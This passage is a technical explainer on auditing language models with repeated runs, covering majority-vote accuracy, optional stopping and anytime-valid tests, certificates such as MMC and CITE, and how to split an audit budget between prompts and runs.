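| 0.3 on every prompt | 30% | 22% | 8% | 0% |

The first two models give A equally often, but their majority-vote results differ more as the number of runs increases. The third model gives A in a third of its answers, yet with enough runs A would win the vote on most prompts. In the last row, a behaviour that occurs in three out of ten answers almost disappears from the results after voting, so voting is a poor way to find rare behaviours.

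The right figure to use depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks a question once gets one run, so the rate describes what these users will see. If a system takes several answers and acts on the majority, as BT-APE does when it labels requirements, the share of prompts describes the system better. The auditor should then use the same number of runs as the system, because the share changes with that number.

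Votes can also hide strong leans in opposite directions. Liu shows that prompts with probabilities q and 1 − q cancel exactly, whatever the number of runs. If a model gives A with probability 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, A wins half of the votes on average, just as it would for a model with q = 0.5 on every prompt. The two models are easy to tell apart by their counts. With ten runs per prompt, most votes would be close to 9–1 or 1–9 for the first model and close to even for the second.

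On a benchmark, some questions have a q above one half and others a q below it, so more votes can raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others. Liu constructs five sets of questions on which a single run is right 75% of the time. As the votes increase, accuracy stays constant on one set, falls on another and rises slowly on a third. On a fourth set it rises and then falls, and on the fifth it falls and then rises. Liu also cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions first rose with more votes and then fell.

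### Estimating the gain from voting with two runs per item

An auditor cannot tell from single-run accuracy whether voting will help, but can learn much more from a second run of each item. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) gives a method for yes-or-no tasks with known answers. The auditor runs each item twice and records how often both answers are right, only one is right, or neither is.

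These records give two quantities. The mean, μ, is the probability that a single run is right, averaged over items. The correlation, ρ, measures how strongly success on one run of an item goes with success on another run of the same item. It is a within-prompt correlation, applied to whether the answers are correct. If ν is the probability that both runs are right, then

ρ = (ν − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ))

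If ρ is 1, the model always gets a given item right or always gets it wrong, and voting changes nothing. If ρ is 0, every item has the same success probability, μ, and the majority formula applies directly. In between, many different sets of items fit the same two numbers, so Liu calculates the lowest and highest accuracy that any of them could have. For three votes, with s = μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ), the limits are

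lowest = μ + s × (2μ(1 − ρ) − 1)

highest = μ + s × (2μ + 2ρ(1 − μ) − 1)

With a mean of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.3, s is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.112. The accuracy of a majority vote of three then lies between 0.8 + 0.112 × 0.12, or 81.3%, and 0.8 + 0.112 × 0.72, or 88.1%. In this case three votes are certain to improve on one, by between 1.3 and 8.1 percentage points.

The uncertainty arises because two runs per item are too few to distinguish the cases that produce these limits, however many items there are. At the lower limit, the model is always right on about 55% of items and right with probability 0.56 on the rest, where voting helps only a little. At the upper limit, it is always wrong on 7% of items and right with probability 0.86 on the others.

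When the mean is above one half, a gain is guaranteed if ρ is less than 1 − 1/(2μ), which is 0.375 in this example. This condition holds exactly when items with one right and one wrong answer are more than twice as common as items with two wrong answers. In the example, these two groups make up 22.4% and 8.8% of all items, respectively.

Two runs are much less useful for predicting the accuracy of large votes. For the same mean and correlation, Liu's formulas allow accuracy under unlimited voting to be anywhere between 65% and 100%. It could be as low as 65% because about a third of the items could have a success probability just below one half. On those items, a majority of three votes would be only slightly less accurate than a single run, but a majority of hundreds of votes would be wrong nearly every time.

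This arithmetic applies whether or not a success is a correct answer. If an auditor counts verdict A as a success, μ is the rate of A, and the limits apply to the share of prompts on which A wins a three-run vote.

### What Liu's experiments found

Liu tested the method on two tasks. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and in QNLI, it decides whether a sentence answers a question. Three small open-weight models answered 8,192 items from each task five times at each of three temperatures. The table shows five of the 18 combinations of model, task and temperature, with gains over a single run in percentage points.

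| Task, model and temperature | Accuracy, one run | Correlation | Gain, three votes | Gain, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, Qwen2.5-7B, 0.2 | 84.2% | 0.98 | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| QNLI, Llama 3.1-8B, 1.0 | 78.1% | 0.56 | +1.39 | +2.03 |
| QNLI, Phi-4-mini, 2.0 | 80.2% | 0.52 | +1.34 | +1.98 |
| QQP, Llama 3.1-8B, 0.2 | 65.3% | 0.87 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| QQP, Llama 3.1-8B, 2.0 | 60.2% | 0.23 | +1.73 | +2.57 |

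Voting barely changed accuracy where the correlation was high. Qwen's first two answers at temperature 0.2 disagreed on only 51 of the 8,192 QNLI items. Three-vote accuracy can differ from single-run accuracy by at most half the rate of disagreement, so two runs were enough to rule out a worthwhile gain. After allowing for sampling error and the 18 combinations, Liu puts the maximum gain at 0.46 points.

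A large gain from voting can reflect a high error rate in single runs. On QQP, raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 added random errors that voting could correct, but its five-vote accuracy at 2.0 was still below its single-run accuracy at 0.2. Voting can also change which model scores higher. On QNLI, Phi-4-mini at temperature 2.0 was 0.86 points behind Llama at 0.2 with one run and 1.04 points ahead with five votes.

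Liu then fixed two further set-ups and tested each on 6,144 new draws. In the first, Llama judged longer QQP pairs at temperature 2.0. In the second, Phi-4-mini answered QNLI questions at the same temperature, with one of eight wordings chosen at random for each run. Two runs per item were enough to guarantee, with joint 95% confidence, that a majority vote of three would gain at least 0.70 points in the first set-up and 0.72 in the second. When a third run was added on 1,024 of the draws, the actual gains were 3.22 and 4.65 points. The guarantees are much lower because they hold even for the least favourable set of items that fits the data.

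The second gain made up for only part of what Phi-4-mini lost when the wording varied. On the same 1,024 draws, the model reached 84.3% with a single run of one direct question, against 81.2% with three votes over the varied wordings.

The method fails if the runs are not independent. Liu showed this on 128 arithmetic problems by copying each answer three times, as a provider might do by reusing stored answers. The first two answers then always agreed, so the method predicted a single accuracy for every number of votes, with no uncertainty. The actual accuracy of larger votes differed from this prediction by up to 0.78 points.

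### Ties and even numbers of runs

An even number of runs can end in a tie. If q is 0.6, ten runs tie 20% of the time. A wins outright 63% of the time, and breaking ties with a fair coin toss would raise this to 73%, the same as for nine runs.

The figures match because the tenth run matters only if the first nine split 5–4, when it can turn a narrow win into a tie. Such a tie is equally likely to replace a win for A or a win for B, so the effects cancel. The tenth run therefore adds nothing to the vote, but it still adds information to the count and the estimate of q.

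*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) considers three ways to handle a tie. The auditor can report no consensus, query the model again until one answer leads, or choose among the leaders at random. Reporting the tie seems best for an audit, since a tie is informative and a random choice hides it. Querying again after a tie violates the binomial test's assumption that the number of runs was fixed in advance.

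A fixed rule for breaking ties can bias the result, as the alphabetical rule in *Place Matters* might. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) took the most frequent of 50 answers and broke ties in favour of the lowest-numbered one. Ties occurred in 7.5% of votes on AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, and in 0.8% of votes on the four-option questions of GPQA-Diamond. Because the rule could favour small numbers on AIME, the researchers repeated the analysis with random tie-breaking. Their main measure, a ratio usually between 0.6 and 1, changed by at most 0.009. An auditor who keeps the full counts can make the same check without new runs.

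### Plurality among many answers

When there are many possible answers, the right one can win without a majority, depending on how the other votes split. If the model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and all its errors are the same wrong answer, taking a vote over three runs lowers the probability of a correct result to 0.352. If the errors are spread evenly over six wrong answers, the right one can also win a random draw after a three-way tie, and the probability rises to 0.472. More votes would continue both trends, because a plurality vote increasingly favours the single most probable answer, even when its probability is below one half.

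Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give a starker example. A researcher has stored 20 answers to a question, 8 of them correct, and draws 9 at random for a vote. If the 12 wrong answers are identical, the correct answer wins 20.5% of the time. If they all differ from one another, it wins 97.8% of the time. A log that marks each answer only as right or wrong is the same in both cases, so the researcher cannot use it to predict the vote's outcome.

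Liu's method uses only such right-or-wrong marks, so for questions with many possible answers, its limits describe how often the right answer gets more than half of the votes. This can be lower than how often the right answer wins a plurality vote. In a test on 496 arithmetic problems, the right answer got more than half of the votes in 92.7% of nine-run votes and won 93.3% of plurality votes when ties were broken at random.

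A majority vote also needs a rule for unusable answers. If three runs give one correct answer and two unreadable ones, the correct answer wins when unreadable answers are excluded from the vote. If they count as two different wrong answers, the result is a three-way tie, and a random tie-break picks the correct answer only a third of the time.

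## Adding runs until the verdict is clear

An auditor who gets 8 of 10 in the CV example may want to make ten more runs and test again. The extra data are fine, but the binomial p-value assumes that the auditor fixed the number of runs in advance. If the auditor adds runs only after a nonsignificant result, which statisticians call optional stopping, a model with no lean has another chance of producing a significant count.

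### How extra looks raise the false positive rate

Suppose the auditor named A in advance and planned five runs, so the result is significant only if all five verdicts are A. If a model is equally likely to return A or B, 32 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten verdicts begin with five As. If the first five runs are not unanimous, the auditor makes five more and applies the ten-run threshold of nine As. Five more sequences now count as significant, those whose only B is in the first five runs. The false positive rate rises from 32/1,024 to 37/1,024, or 3.1% to 3.6%.

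The increase is small because the ten-run threshold is strict. An auditor who had announced this two-stage plan beforehand could defend it, since 3.6% is below 5%. Checking more often raises the false-positive rate further. If the auditor tests after every run from the fifth onward, the rate reaches 5.1% by the tenth run and 9.9% by the twentieth. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports a simulation in which 100 looks at the data produced false positives in 37.6% of studies.

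An auditor who keeps adding runs without limit and tests for significance after each one is certain to get a false positive eventually, even if the model favors neither verdict. The lead needed for significance grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the lead in a series of fair coin tosses eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of that square root, though this can take an enormous number of runs.

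Readers cannot correct for looks they don't know about. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) points out that the actual error rate cannot be calculated if the researcher never specified the number of looks. It adds that a researcher can still control the rate by making the threshold stricter at each look. For example, the auditor could allow 2.5% at the first look, 1.25% at the second and half the previous amount at each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

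### A test that allows stopping at any time

An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate even if the auditor checks after every run and stops at will. In the simplest version, the auditor bets against chance, starting with an imaginary stake of 1. The auditor multiplies the stake by 1.5 after each A and by 0.5 after each B, and rejects chance if the stake ever reaches 20.

If q is one half, the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, so the bet is fair. No stopping rule can make a fair bet profitable on average, because the stake can never go below zero. Suppose the auditor stops when the stake reaches 20. If that happened in more than 1 trial in 20, the average final stake would be above 1, which is impossible. The false positive rate is therefore at most 5%, however many runs the auditor makes. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The 5% limit also holds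 for a lean towards B, since the average multiplier is then below 1.

The multipliers come from comparing two values of q. An A is 1.5 times as probable if q is 0.75 as if q is 0.5, and a B is half as probable, so the stake is the likelihood ratio between these two values. Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test uses the same ratio, and *ConSol* (2025) applies Wald's test to repeated answers from language models.

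An auditor who can keep adding runs needs more unanimous runs than one who fixes the number in advance. Seven straight As raise the stake to 17.1, which is not enough, and eight raise it to 25.6, so the auditor needs eight unanimous runs, compared with five for the fixed one-sided test. An auditor who has not named a verdict in advance can put half of the initial stake on A and half on B, and then needs ten unanimous runs, compared with six for the fixed two-sided test.

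In the CV example, eight As and two Bs leave a stake of 6.4, assuming it did not reach 20 along the way. The auditor can continue, and three more As would bring the stake to 21.6. This is legitimate only if the auditor did not switch to the betting test after a failed binomial test, because switching would give a second chance of a false positive.

With these multipliers, the stake tends to grow only if q is above 0.63. If q is 0.6, the stake tends to shrink, and the test will probably never detect the lean. With smaller bets, such as multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the test would eventually detect it but would need more runs when the lean is strong. The methods below avoid having to choose a single bet size by spreading the stake over several sizes or by adjusting the bet as votes come in.

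### The Martingale Majority Certificate

With many possible answers, an auditor may not know which one to bet on. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) proposes a stopping rule that follows whichever answer is ahead. The rule, called the Martingale Majority Certificate (MMC), aims to certify that the leading answer is the mode, the answer the model is most likely to give, with an error probability of at most ε. "Martingale" is the mathematical term for a fair game like the bet above.

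Before each run, the procedure notes the current leader and runner-up. It then updates two stakes:

- The leader's stake against the runner-up grows if the run gives the leader and shrinks if it gives the runner-up. Other answers leave it unchanged.
- The leader's stake against all remaining answers combined grows if the run gives the leader and shrinks if it gives anything except the leader or the runner-up. A vote for the runner-up leaves it unchanged.

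Sampling stops when both stakes have reached 1/ε, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%. An answer is the mode if it is more probable than the runner-up and more probable than all the remaining answers combined. It doesn't need an absolute majority, so an answer with a probability of 0.4 meets both conditions if the runner-up has 0.35 and the rest share 0.25.

The cost depends mainly on the gap between the top two answers. If their probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the first stake needs roughly

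2(p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε)

runs. At ε = 5%, this is about 17 runs for probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, 150 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 420 for 0.4 and 0.3.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested the rule on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. With a maximum of 100 runs per problem and ε = 10%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used 74.9 runs on average. Its majority answers were right 62.2% of the time, the same as with all 100 runs. With a maximum of 10 runs, it used 9.7 on average, so the rule saved almost no runs. Raising ε to 40% with the 100-run maximum only lowered the average to 73.1, presumably because many problems had no answer clearly ahead and used all 100 runs.

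When the procedure reaches the limit on runs, it returns the leading answer but marks the result as an abstention. An auditor should report such a case as undecided. *BARS* (2026) includes refusal as a formal output of its stopping rule, for questions the available budget cannot settle.

### Certifying an answer named in advance

Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, identify two weaknesses in the MMC. One arises when answers have a long tail. If the mode has a probability of 0.25 and hundreds of rare answers share most of the rest, the mode is less probable than the others combined, so the second stake will rarely reach its threshold. The other is a gap in the error guarantee. The stakes carry over when the leader changes during sampling, so a new leader can benefit from votes for the old one. The published proof covers only cases in which the leader is no better than its rivals in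 every round, but the rule can certify a wrong answer in other cases too. Ota and colleagues repair the proof by keeping separate stakes for each combination of leader and rivals, which requires more runs. The gap may matter little in practice, since the original rule falsely certified an answer in at most 1.4% of their simulated trials at a nominal error rate of 5%.

CITE requires the auditor to name a target answer before sampling. It bets on the target against its closest observed rival, and certifies the target as the unique mode once the stake reaches 3/ε, or 60 for a 5% error rate. The threshold is three times 1/ε because CITE divides its error allowance among three possible failures.

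The other two failures concern answers that have not appeared yet. After t runs, CITE calculates an upper limit u on the probability of any single unseen answer, the smallest u for which (1 − u)ᵗ/u is at most ε/3. After nine runs this limit is still about 42%. CITE also calculates a lower limit on the target's probability that remains valid throughout sampling. It stops only when the target's lower limit exceeds the upper limit for unseen answers and, if a rival has appeared, the stake has reached its threshold.

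When a model always gave the same answer, CITE stopped after nine runs and the MMC after seven. The table gives other results at ε = 5%. Each percentage is the share of trials that ended in a certificate, and the run counts are averages over those trials only.

| Model and task | Maximum runs | CITE | MMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, emergency-room triage | 64 | 98.3%, 10.6 runs | 98.8%, 8.2 runs |
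| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2026 | 64 | 72.4%, 21.8 runs | 67.1%, 15.9 runs |
| Qwen3-30B, AIME 2026 | 1,024 | 94.4%, 113.7 runs | 79.8%, 57.8 runs |
| gpt-oss-20b, science olympiad | 1,024 | 47.5%, 494.7 runs | 20.0%, 24.3 runs |

The MMC's run counts in the last two rows are low partly because it certified only the easier cases. CITE's advantage is largest where answers are most scattered. On the olympiad questions, gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 different answers per problem. In one simulation with a long tail, CITE certified the mode within 512 runs in 93% of trials, while the MMC did so in 0.2% of trials even with 2,048 runs.

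Ota and colleagues gave CITE an advantage in this comparison by setting its target to the most frequent of 1,000 stored answers, so it always started with the right target. An auditor without a prior hypothesis would need a separate pilot batch to find the target. When the researchers set the target to the runner-up instead, no method falsely certified it in more than 5.2% of trials on any problem, which is consistent with the 5% limit.

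For an audit with two verdicts, such as the CV example, the long tail doesn't matter and the simple bet is enough. CITE is more useful for open questions, where the auditor can't list the possible answers. Neither certificate shows that the answer is true, because voting amplifies the mode "whether right or wrong" (Li and Long, 2026, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*).

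Both methods also require independent runs. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) considers runs that all continue from the same randomly drawn opening of a reasoning text, as some software does to save computation. It proves that the simple betting test remains valid for that opening, but not for the prompt's overall q. To test q, the auditor has to draw new openings, because more runs from the same opening cannot fix the problem.

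### The Bayesian stopping rule of Best-of-∞

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, aim instead to match the accuracy of a vote with unlimited runs while using as few runs as possible. After each run, their algorithm calculates a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the votes support the claim that the current leader is the mode. The prior is a Dirichlet process, which allows for answers that have not appeared yet. Sampling stops when the Bayes factor reaches a chosen threshold or the number of runs reaches a maximum.

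With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average of about 3 adaptive runs was as accurate as 10 fixed runs, and about 10 adaptive runs were as accurate as 100. But the theorem behind the method guarantees the right mode only as both the threshold and the maximum go to infinity, and it gives no error rate for any particular threshold.

With the settings used in the experiments, two matching answers produce a Bayes factor of about 37, enough to pass the threshold of 30 used in some of the tests. A model evenly split between two answers will give the same answer on its first two runs half the time. The stopping rule assigns little probability to answers it has not seen, so it stops early on easy mathematics problems, where a first agreement is usually reliable. In a bias audit, where an even split is the hypothesis under test, stopping this early would often produce false positives.

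Some Bayes factors avoid this problem. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a Bayes factor against a simple null hypothesis controls the false positive rate under optional stopping if its prior does not depend on the sample size. An auditor can therefore compare q = 0.5 with a fixed prior over other values of q and reject q = 0.5 when the Bayes factor reaches 20. This result does not apply to the Best-of-∞ rule, because that rule compares different hypotheses, chosen according to which answer is ahead.

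### When to fix the number of runs

If the auditor knows how many runs the budget allows and will make them all anyway, a fixed test is usually better. No anytime-valid test can have more power at a planned sample size than the best test designed for that size. With q at 0.8 and a maximum of 20 runs, the fixed one-sided test detects the lean in 80% of trials and the betting test in 72%, but the betting test uses only 14.6 runs on average. Both tests have a false positive rate of 2.1%.

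The loss can be much greater when there are many possible answers. In one of Ota and colleagues' simulations, a fixed test with 64 runs certified the mode in 51% of trials, compared with 19% for CITE with a maximum of 64 runs.

Early stopping also distorts the estimate of q. In the 20-run example, 17% of trials end after eight straight As, giving a vote share of 100%, although the true probability is 80%. The Wilson interval does not correct for this because it assumes a fixed number of runs. An auditor who cares more about the size of the lean than whether it exists should fix the number of runs in advance or use an interval designed for continuous monitoring.

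Stopping early saves nothing if the auditor sends all the calls in parallel, because the answers arrive at about the same time and the auditor pays for every one. A fixed number of runs is also safer if the provider controls the sampling. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can generate and charge for more answers than a stopping rule requires, while making each extra answer look necessary.

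Sequential tests are most useful when runs are expensive and the auditor knows little about q. If the model gives the same answer in nearly all runs, the trial ends after perhaps ten, and the auditor can spend the rest of the budget on other prompts.

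## Testing across many prompts

Suppose the auditor in the CV example now tests for a lean across prompts, using 24 versions of the prompt with different jobs, CVs and pairs of names, and runs each version five times. A is always the CV with a name from one particular group, and its position varies at random. These are the invented results:

| Votes for A, out of 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
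| Number of prompts | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The model picks A in 80 of the 120 runs, or 67%, and A wins the vote on 17 of the 24 prompts. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the auditor counts runs or prompts.

### Why more runs of one prompt reveal little about others

Fresh runs of one prompt are independent only when its q is held fixed. An auditor who wants to generalise to other prompts has to allow for differences in q, and all five runs of a prompt share the same q. For the 80 runs that gave A, another run of the same prompt also gave A 82% of the time on average, compared with 66% for a run of a different prompt.

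In an extreme case, a model might always pick A on half of all possible prompts and always pick B on the other half, and so have no overall lean. An auditor who ran one of these prompts 100 times would get 100 identical verdicts and a very small p-value. That p-value would be correct for the one prompt, but the auditor would know no more about the other prompts than after a single run.

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests comparing two models on the same questions should not treat repeated runs as independent evidence. Suppose only the first model is right on 12 questions and only the second is right on 8. A one-sided binomial test gives a p-value of 0.25. If the auditor runs both models ten times and their answers never vary, pooling the runs gives counts of 120 and 80, and the p-value falls to 0.003. With enough identical runs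 it would approach zero, although the auditor learned nothing after the first.

### What each test measures

Three common tests give quite different p-values for the 24 prompts.

| Test | Data | Two-sided p-value | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled binomial test | 80 of 120 runs | 0.0003 | The average q on these 24 prompts is one half |
| Sign test | 17 of 24 majorities | 0.064 | On similar prompts, A and B are equally likely to win a five-run vote |
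| t-test | 24 vote shares | 0.034 | The average q on similar prompts is one half |

The pooled test is valid for the 24 prompts themselves. If q is one half on all of them, the 120 runs are independent coin tosses. If q varies but averages one half, the total number of As varies less than it would in 120 coin tosses, because the variance of a run, q(1 − q), is largest when q is one half. This makes the test stricter than necessary. The auditor can therefore conclude that the model leans towards A on average over these exact prompts.

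Extending that conclusion to other prompts is a mistake. If the average q over all similar prompts were one half, and q varied between prompts about as much as it seems to here, the pooled test would show a significant lean in about 22% of audits of this size. With 100 runs per prompt, it would do so in about 78%, so collecting more runs per prompt would raise the false positive rate.

The sign test uses only which side won each prompt, so each prompt counts once, however many runs it has. It ignores the margins, which matter here because nine of A's wins were unanimous and only three of B's were. The t-test uses the margins by treating the 24 vote shares as 24 observations. Their mean is 0.667 and standard deviation is 0.362, so the standard error is 0.362/√24, or 0.074. The mean is therefore 2.26 standard errors above one half. This test assumes that the average of 24 shares is roughly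 normally distributed.

The t-test fits claims about the rate of a behaviour, and the sign test fits claims about the share of prompts it wins. The auditor has to choose between them before seeing the results, because only the t-test is significant at the 5% level here.

The same distinction affects confidence intervals. The 95% interval is about 0.60 to 0.73 for the average q on these 24 prompts, and 0.51 to 0.82 for the average on similar prompts. A Wilson interval for 80 of 120 runs is 0.58 to 0.74, which is too wide for the 24 prompts and too narrow for similar prompts.

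Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this error on real data. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times. For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for estimating performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for estimating performance on the same 99 problems. In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled 95% interval contained the average for the wider population of problems only 60% to 72% of the time. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

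### Kübler and colleagues' tests for changes in a model

Kübler and colleagues wanted to detect whether a model becomes less accurate when it is modified to run more efficiently. One common method is to store the model's numbers with fewer bits. Their main test, an exact one-sided version of McNemar's test from 1947, compares the two versions question by question and discards questions that both get right or both get wrong. Of the remaining questions, only the original answers b correctly, and only the modified version answers the other c correctly. If the two versions are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and a probability of one half. The p-value is the probability, under this distribution, of a count at least as large as the observed b.

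This is a sign test in which each question contributes one direction. The one-sided p-value is valid because the researchers decided in advance to look only for losses. The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. A changed score is a right answer that became wrong or a wrong one that became right.

| Change to the model or set-up | Scores changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | p-value |
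|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical rerun) | 1.31% | 163 | 168 | 0.63 |
| Different type of GPU | 2.73% | 327 | 363 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit numbers (FP8) | 8.71% | 1,095 | 1,106 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention memory (KV-FP8) | 9.03% | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.63% | 1,816 | 1,378 | below 0.00001 |

The identical rerun changed 331 scores, including 328 (6.56%) of the scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. Four of the six benchmarks had no changes. A long written solution probably gives small rounding errors more chances to change a word and then everything after it. The percentages understate how often the answers changed, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves the score the same.

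The FP8 and KV-FP8 versions changed almost the same number of scores, but only KV-FP8 lowered clearly more scores than it raised, so the number of changes is poor evidence of damage. The test can detect small losses because it ignores the thousands of questions on which nothing changed. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, a loss of 0.29 percentage points was significant (p = 0.025).

McNemar's test needs a single right-or-wrong score per question. When each question is run several times, Kübler and colleagues average the scores and use a permutation test. If the two versions are equally good, it shouldn't matter which average belongs to which version. The software therefore swaps the two averages for a random selection of questions, recalculates the overall difference and repeats the process many times. If k of m shuffles give a difference at least as large as the original one, the p-value is (k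 + 1)/(m + 1).

The test on gpt-oss-20b used 24 runs per question and 100,000 shuffles. A plain rerun gave a p-value of 0.76. Limiting the model to 32,000 tokens of context lowered its accuracy by 7 points and gave a p-value of 0.00001, the lowest that 100,000 shuffles can produce.

The method can also compare one model with a baseline. The auditor subtracts one half from each of the 24 vote shares, and a computer tries all of the roughly 16.8 million ways to reverse the signs of the differences. The two-sided p-value is 0.041, close to the t-test's 0.034. The permutation test does not assume a normal distribution, but its null hypothesis is that vote shares on similar prompts are spread symmetrically around one half.

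### The within-prompt correlation and the effective number of runs

The number of independent runs that the 120 runs are equivalent to depends on the within-prompt correlation, ρ. The more similar runs on the same prompt are, relative to runs on different prompts, the higher ρ is.

Let μ be the average of q over prompts. A single run on a randomly chosen prompt has variance μ(1 − μ). The variance of the sum of R runs on that prompt includes R of these variances and R(R − 1) covariances, each equal to ρμ(1 − μ). Dividing by R² gives the variance of the vote share:

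variance of a vote share = μ(1 − μ)/R × [1 + (R − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is called the design effect. If the 120 runs were independent, the vote shares would have a variance of 0.667 × 0.333 / 5, or 0.044. Their actual variance is 0.131, which is 2.95 times as large. Setting 1 + 4ρ equal to 2.95 gives a within-prompt correlation of about 0.49.

For N prompts, the effective number of runs is

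effective runs = NR / [1 + (R − 1)ρ]

This is 120/2.95, or about 41. The auditor's 120 runs estimate the average over similar prompts only as precisely as 41 runs on 41 different prompts would. As R grows, the effective number approaches N/ρ, so these 24 prompts can never give more precision than about 49 independent runs.

Measured correlations vary widely. Zhou and colleagues found values from 0.59 to 0.95 across their models, with a median of 0.74. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on two benchmarks, mostly with 64 runs per question, and found values from 0.30 to 0.77. But one of the paper's standard error formulas divides by the total number of runs, as if they were all independent. With 64 runs per question and a correlation of 0.5, that would make an interval meant to cover new questions almost six times too narrow. A later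 formula in the paper handles the two sources of variation correctly.

Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend the correlation as a measure of an agent's consistency. This can mislead, because the correlation depends on how much the prompts differ as well as on how much runs of the same prompt differ. A model with q = 0.9 on every prompt is fairly consistent, but its within-prompt correlation is zero.

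### More prompts or more runs

The variance of the overall average has two parts. One comes from the choice of prompts, and the other from the randomness of the runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates them with the law of total variance. Let V be the variance of q between prompts and W the average of q(1 − q) within them. With N prompts and R runs on each,

variance of the average = (V + W/R) / N

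More runs shrink only the part that contains W, while more prompts shrink both.

The auditor estimates W by calculating p(1 − p) from the vote share p on each prompt, averaging the results and multiplying by R/(R − 1), which corrects for the small number of runs. For the 24 prompts this gives 0.121. The variance of the vote shares, 0.131, includes W/R of run-to-run noise, so V is 0.131 − 0.024, or 0.107. The within-prompt correlation, V/(V + W), is 0.47. This is slightly below the earlier 0.49 because the two methods treat small samples differently.

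The formula predicts the standard error of other designs, assuming that new prompts resemble the existing ones.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 24 prompts, 5 runs each | 120 | 0.074 |
| 24 prompts, 10 runs each | 240 | 0.070 |
| 24 prompts, unlimited runs | unlimited | 0.067 |
| 48 prompts, 5 runs each | 240 | 0.052 |
| 60 prompts, 2 runs each | 120 | 0.053 |
| 120 prompts, 1 run each | 120 | 0.044 |

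Doubling the runs on the same prompts would reduce the standard error by only 5%, and unlimited runs would reduce it by 10%. Spreading the original 120 runs over 120 prompts would reduce it by 41%. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that, compared with one run per problem, unlimited runs would have narrowed the intervals by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems, so there was little randomness for repetition to remove.

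If prompts are free, one run on each is the most precise design. But good prompts take time to write and check. Suppose a new prompt costs as much as c runs. N prompts then cost N(c + R), and for a fixed budget the variance is proportional to

(V + W/R)(c + R) = Vc + W + VR + Wc/R

Only the last two terms depend on R. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs per prompt is

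R = √(Wc/V)

For the 24 prompts, the best number of runs per prompt is 1.06 × √c, where c is the cost of writing a prompt divided by the cost of a run. If writing a prompt costs as much as 22 runs, five runs per prompt is best. The number need not be exact. With the same total budget, two runs per prompt would raise the standard error by less than 7%, and ten would raise it by less than 4%.

An auditor who makes only one run per prompt cannot separate V from W, and so cannot tell whether more runs per prompt would help. Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs per problem, then using the rest of the budget on new problems. A claim about an individual prompt still requires enough runs of that prompt.

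Miller warns against setting the temperature to zero to remove run-to-run noise. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is 1/12 and W is 1/6, so unlimited runs would remove two thirds of the variance of a single run. If every q becomes 0 or 1 at temperature zero, W disappears but V rises to 1/4. The total variance is then the same as it was for a single run at the original temperature, and repetition can no longer reduce it. Changing the temperature also means that the auditor is measuring a different behaviour.

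All these formulas assume that the prompts are independent. If the auditor made the 24 prompts by putting four pairs of names into each of six job advertisements, prompts that share an advertisement may have similar values of q. The auditor should then treat the six advertisements as the independent units. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

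Adding prompts can't remove the influence of anything they all share. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* for scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and carries out its actions. They estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably each of 22 benchmarks ranks the underlying models. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised this reliability by at most 0.097, because the ranking also depended on which scaffold ran the model. If all 24 CV prompts demand an answer in the same format, adding more prompts with that format won't remove a lean that the format causes.

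### Mixed models and the NIST report

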